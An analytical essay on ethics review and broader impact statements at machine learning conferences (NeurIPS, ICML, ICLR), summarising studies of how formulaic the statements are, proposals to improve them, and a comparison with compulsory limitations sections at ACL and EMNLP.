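The two conferences are most alike on who can reject a paper, since ethics reviewers at both now only advise. In 2020, a NeurIPS organiser told VentureBeat that flagged papers would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers to be accepted, which is close to a veto. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main reviews as the sole process for accepting or rejecting papers and rejections for gross ethical violations as rare. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who led the ethics review two years earlier, used almost the same words.

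NeurIPS authors, like those at ICML, can still be penalized for failing to discuss harm. The NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers that they need no ethics expert when a problem is clear, and gives the example of a paper that fails to discuss "dual-use implications", meaning that others could use the method to do harm. Reviewers can then ask for a revision or recommend rejection, as they would for any other fixable flaw. NeurIPS is arguably stricter here than in 2020, when the impact section was compulsory but could not be the sole reason for rejecting a paper.

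NeurIPS area chairs are supposed to make sure questionable papers are flagged. ICML area chairs can also dismiss flags, which makes ICML more like ICLR, the other conference its organisers named as a model. ICLR (2023) had five program chairs sort 190 flagged papers. They kept cases such as plagiarism or possibly biased models that nobody had deployed, and sent cases with more immediate risks to the ethics committee. The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail, and five were accepted only after their authors addressed its concerns. To save effort, ICLR prioritised papers with an average review score above 4.5 out of 10.

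ICML has a stronger reason to sort its flags because it has far fewer ethics reviewers. NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers in 2023, or one for every 34 submissions, plus 76 emergency volunteers. ICML had one for about every 440 submissions in 2026. NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take at most five papers for its 2026 conference.

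## Are impact statements boilerplate, and would another format work better?

People who dismiss impact statements as boilerplate usually mean that the statements are formulaic, that authors lack the incentive or training to write good ones, or that writing them doesn't change the research. One of these complaints can be true without the others. For example, an author could write a thoughtful statement without changing the research, or drop a harmful dataset and still write a formulaic statement.

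Most of the evidence comes from NeurIPS papers of 2020 and 2021, written before ICML had its rule on impact statements and before anyone could ask a chatbot to write a plausible one.

### What authors wrote when NeurIPS required a statement

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

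The researchers treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, though a statement of that length can still say little. They read the 361 shorter ones and judged that 185 papers, about 10% of the total, had opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications. Three quarters of the theory papers had some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could opt out.

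Authors also tended to emphasise positive impacts. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author may mention healthcare as a benefit without using a synonym of "positive".

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, looked more closely at a sample of 300 statements from the same year. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%. So the statements covered different subjects, but they may not have said much about them. Jessica Hullman later wrote, in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), that many of the statements were "fairly vacuous", mentioning privacy or fairness without engaging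 with existing research.

### What authors wrote when they had a choice

In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required a section. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the accepted 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9%. Liu and colleagues also read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussions that the search had missed.

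The drop from 90% to about a third suggests that many authors write about impact only when they have to. The page limit may also have contributed. NeurIPS gave authors an extra page in 2021, but they could use it for anything, so a paragraph on harm took up space they could have used for results.

Liu and colleagues then classified a random sample of 231 of these discussions:

| What the authors did | Statements | Share |
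|---|---|---|
| Discussed positive impacts | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about using the work in the wrong setting | 41 | 18% |
| Warned about malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 7.8% |
| Put a way to reduce harm into practice | 5 | 2.2% |

NeurIPS had asked for negative impacts and ways to reduce them, so the low figures for mitigation are disappointing. Some proposals were also very vague. One team warned that others could use its algorithm to identify and discriminate against minorities, then wrote that this "should be ensured" not to happen, without explaining how.

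Authors often passed the responsibility to somebody else by telling practitioners to take care, leaving the problem to future work, or arguing that their paper had the same risks as every other paper in its area. In a paper on clustering (sorting data into groups), the authors acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy problems, but expected no new harm "beyond what is already known".

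This evidence supports the complaint about formulaic writing fairly well, at least for NeurIPS in those two years. But a familiar risk can still be real. If a method for generating faces makes deepfakes easier to produce, its authors should say so even if many other papers already have.

### The case for and against ICML's template

Nobody appears to have counted how many ICML papers from 2024 to 2026 use the template sentence. The 10% opt-out rate at NeurIPS in 2020 is not a useful estimate, because that exemption covered a narrower range of papers.

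The preprint *Tool-Genesis* (2026) shows how little attention an author can pay to the section. Instead of an impact statement, it has ICML's instructions to authors, including the advice to think about whether anything deserves more discussion. Those instructions contain the template, so a text search for the template would count this paper as using it.

Even an accurate count of papers that use the template wouldn't show whether authors misuse it, because the template is appropriate for some papers. A more useful study would sample these papers and ask independent readers which ones had a specific risk that the authors should have discussed.

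The main argument for the template is that it spares authors with nothing specific to say from inventing risks. Without it, someone who proves a result about gradient descent might write that a malicious person could train a harmful model faster. That's true of almost any improvement in training, so readers learn nothing from it. The template at least lets them recognise an empty statement at a glance and skip it.

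The argument against the template is that it makes saying nothing the easiest option. An author with a real risk to discuss can paste in two sentences, while a more honest author does more work and might attract an ethics flag. Hullman found the template slightly amusing because it sounded like what authors would think anyway, that their work is very important to society but unfortunately they have no room to discuss it.

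Liu and colleagues would probably object to the template too. They encourage authors to say whether a harm is specific to their paper or common to the whole area, and to start with the specific ones. They think repeated discussion of common harms would push researchers towards solving them. That effect is doubtful if thousands of authors repeat the same paragraph. But authors who have to sort the harms must at least consider both kinds, which pasting in the template doesn't require.

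ICML could keep most of the template's benefit by asking authors to add one sentence explaining why nothing needs a mention. Authors could write that sentence in a minute for a gradient descent paper but would find it harder for a face recognition paper.

### Whether authors have the incentive and the training

Ashurst and colleagues concluded that NeurIPS in 2020 gave authors few incentives to engage deeply with impact statements and set no standard for their quality. They cite a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe research in which authors did not understand how their statements would be assessed and wished they had examples.

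Employers could also influence impact statements, since a company may not want a frank account of the harm its product could do. About 38% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry. But opt-outs were slightly less common among papers written only by industry authors (7%) than among purely academic ones (11%). The industry figure is based on eight statements, and authors who don't opt out can still leave out embarrassing details.

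ICML has changed some of these incentives. Its reviewers grade the discussion of negative impact, and its warning about flagged papers gives authors a reason to think before they use the template. Researchers have not studied ICML statements as they have NeurIPS statements, so it is unknown whether these changes lead to better ones.

The claim about training has less direct evidence. Hullman thinks it reasonable to assume that machine learning researchers are better at technical problems than at social and ethical ones. Liu and colleagues, who wanted more attention to harm caused by well-meaning users, found that authors kept naming the same few harms, such as deepfakes and surveillance. This repetition is consistent with a lack of training, but authors in a hurry would also choose the most familiar examples.

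Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft of Hullman's post, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on harm before anyone deploys their work. Hullman partly accepted this assumption, since authors know the details better than most critics. But she saw a contradiction in believing both that the consequences are hard to see and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

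That seems a little too strong. People often do better at an unfamiliar task when they have time and help, and the GPT-3 team had both. But most teams can't assign several authors to ethical analysis, and one person writing on the night of the deadline is unlikely to do as well.

### Whether writing a statement changes the research

Only five papers in the 2021 sample reported doing anything about the harms they described. One was about transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. Its authors acknowledged that training such models harms the environment and pointed to their own algorithm, which needed much less computation. But researchers want faster algorithms anyway, so the impact statement probably had little to do with its development.

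Liu and colleagues worried that statements could even do harm, because authors who repeatedly write that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it. The study didn't test this, and writing statements could instead make authors feel more responsible. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some supporters of the requirement said its most valuable part was the thinking it involved, and a change in an author's views may not show in the paper.

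The same study includes 96 ethics reviews of 50 NeurIPS papers from 2021, which give some idea of what outside criticism adds. In 51% of the reviews, the reviewer wanted the authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% the reviewer wanted them to act to reduce harm. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, and only 6% recommended removing any. Discussing two ethical concerns, one reviewer wrote that the authors "do not have to 'fix' them" but should be able to explain how the concerns affected the value of their model.

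Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. After a reviewer objected, one team agreed to make a real change to its research by replacing 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The team said it had used the dataset only because an earlier ICLR paper had.

The reviews probably make authors look more cooperative than they were. Another 215 papers with ethics reviews were rejected and are not public, and NeurIPS checked that authors had followed the recommendations only for papers it had accepted on that condition. At ICLR, Nishi and colleagues found that 83% of 446 flagged resubmissions did not change the methods or procedures at issue. If a reviewer's specific criticism has so little effect, a statement that authors write on their own is unlikely to have much more, unless they start thinking about it early.

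None of these studies has a comparison group. A commenter on Hullman's post, who suspected that impact statements had no effect, suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them, then checking a year later whether those papers seemed less ethical or had affected society differently. Hullman replied that she was not an advocate of the statements and doubted that they were useful, but had accepted that they would probably remain.

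The commenter's test would be easy to run, but it would probably miss the most important effect, which is on the research itself, if authors learn which rule applies to them only when they submit. The organisers would need to tell research groups their rule months ahead, and keep each group under one rule so that people who write several papers don't carry habits from one to another. Measuring whether authors had changed a dataset or added a safety test would also be easier than judging how ethical a paper seems.

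### Citing critics instead of guessing

Hullman proposed that authors discuss impact in the related work section, where they compare their paper with earlier research, and cite published criticism there. The paper on the classroom software would cite what others have written about the dangers of inferring emotions from faces, explain which criticisms apply to its system, and add its authors' own thoughts only where the critics had missed something.

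She gave four reasons:

- Authors have little incentive to be frank about their own work, but the critics they cite don't have the same motive to say as little as possible.
- Authors don't know how reviewers use impact statements, but they already know what to expect if they fail to cite relevant work.
- People who study the social effects of technology are better qualified to write about them, and citing them might bring two divided groups of researchers closer together.
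- Authors often write the related work section early, so they might find a problem while they can still change the project. Hullman was less convinced that this would make much difference.

The commenter who had proposed the random test thought compulsory citations would make things worse. Authors would copy the same citations from paper to paper, whatever their quality, and cite whatever critical work they could find just before the deadline. Some new research has no critical literature yet. Critics would rush to write the standard critique of each popular method, and better papers that came later would go unread. The commenter argued that an empty statement "merely wastes time", while a compulsory citation also rewards bad scholarship.

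Hullman accepted that her proposal could create its own industry and more work for authors, but she was less pessimistic about the overall result. She assumed authors with low-risk papers could still choose not to discuss impact. For technology with serious risks, such as self-driving cars, she thought critics and engineers needed to talk to each other, though she conceded that a rule for all authors might never achieve that.

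The objection is convincing if every author must cite a critic, but much weaker if only those who identify a specific risk must do so, because fewer authors would then need a citation they don't care about. Reviewers can also check a citation more easily than a prediction. Hullman thought researchers could test whether her format was easier for authors and led to better writing, which would be simpler than measuring effects on society.

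Language models could help authors find such work, but they could also lead to the ritual that the commenter feared. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a model checked authors' answers to the paper checklist. In one example, its feedback on a dataset paper was to discuss biased training, privacy and the environmental impact of computing, and to cite existing literature on similar technologies. This advice is reasonable but would suit many dataset papers, so authors who followed it without much thought would produce longer boilerplate with references.

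### What happened when limitations sections became compulsory

The limitations sections in papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, are a useful comparison for ICML's impact statements. EMNLP made these sections compulsory in 2022, and ACL did so in 2023. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied 16,067 of these sections from 2020 to 2025.

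Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share rose to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. The jump was so sudden that the rule almost certainly caused it, although other things also changed in the field over those years.

The researchers used a language model to label the content of each section, after comparing its labels with those of human readers on 150 papers. The median section had about 140 words in 2025, close to the median of 138 for the NeurIPS statements of 2020. But the average number of different kinds of limitation in a section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025.

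By 2025, authors stated a limitation of scope in more than 65% of the sections, up from about 30% in 2020. They wrote, for example, that they had tested only small models or only English text. These sentences are formulaic but useful, because readers learn from them where the results may not hold.

Authors also tended to soften the limitations they admitted. The statement right after a limitation, when it wasn't another limitation, was a plan for future work in 40% of cases, compared with 33% if the order had been random. The statement right before a limitation, when it wasn't another limitation, was a report of strong results in 17.5% of cases, compared with 12% in random order. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section with no explicit limitation. Some of their authors wrote only that they would like to extend the work, leaving readers to infer what was missing.

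The sections were rather uniform across research areas. The researchers compared 29 areas on 40 kinds of limitation, and only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed clearly from the average. So many comparisons required a strict statistical threshold, which would hide smaller differences. Some of the differences they found make sense. For example, papers on human-centred language technology mentioned societal and ethical risks nearly six times as often as expected.

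Fewer than 2% of ACL papers from 2021 to 2025 mentioned societal and ethical risks in their limitations section, and fewer than 2% mentioned potential misuse there. The study did not cover the rest of each paper, where authors may have discussed these risks. But a general question about limitations apparently does not lead many authors to write about harm, so ICML could not simply replace its impact statement with a limitations section.

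Limitations are also easier to write about, because authors know which languages they tested but can only guess what other people will do with their method. ICML could make its impact statement question easier by also asking authors which risks they looked for, whom they consulted, and what they changed as a result. Authors could still answer "nothing", but they would find it harder to hide that with a general discussion of risks such as deepfakes.
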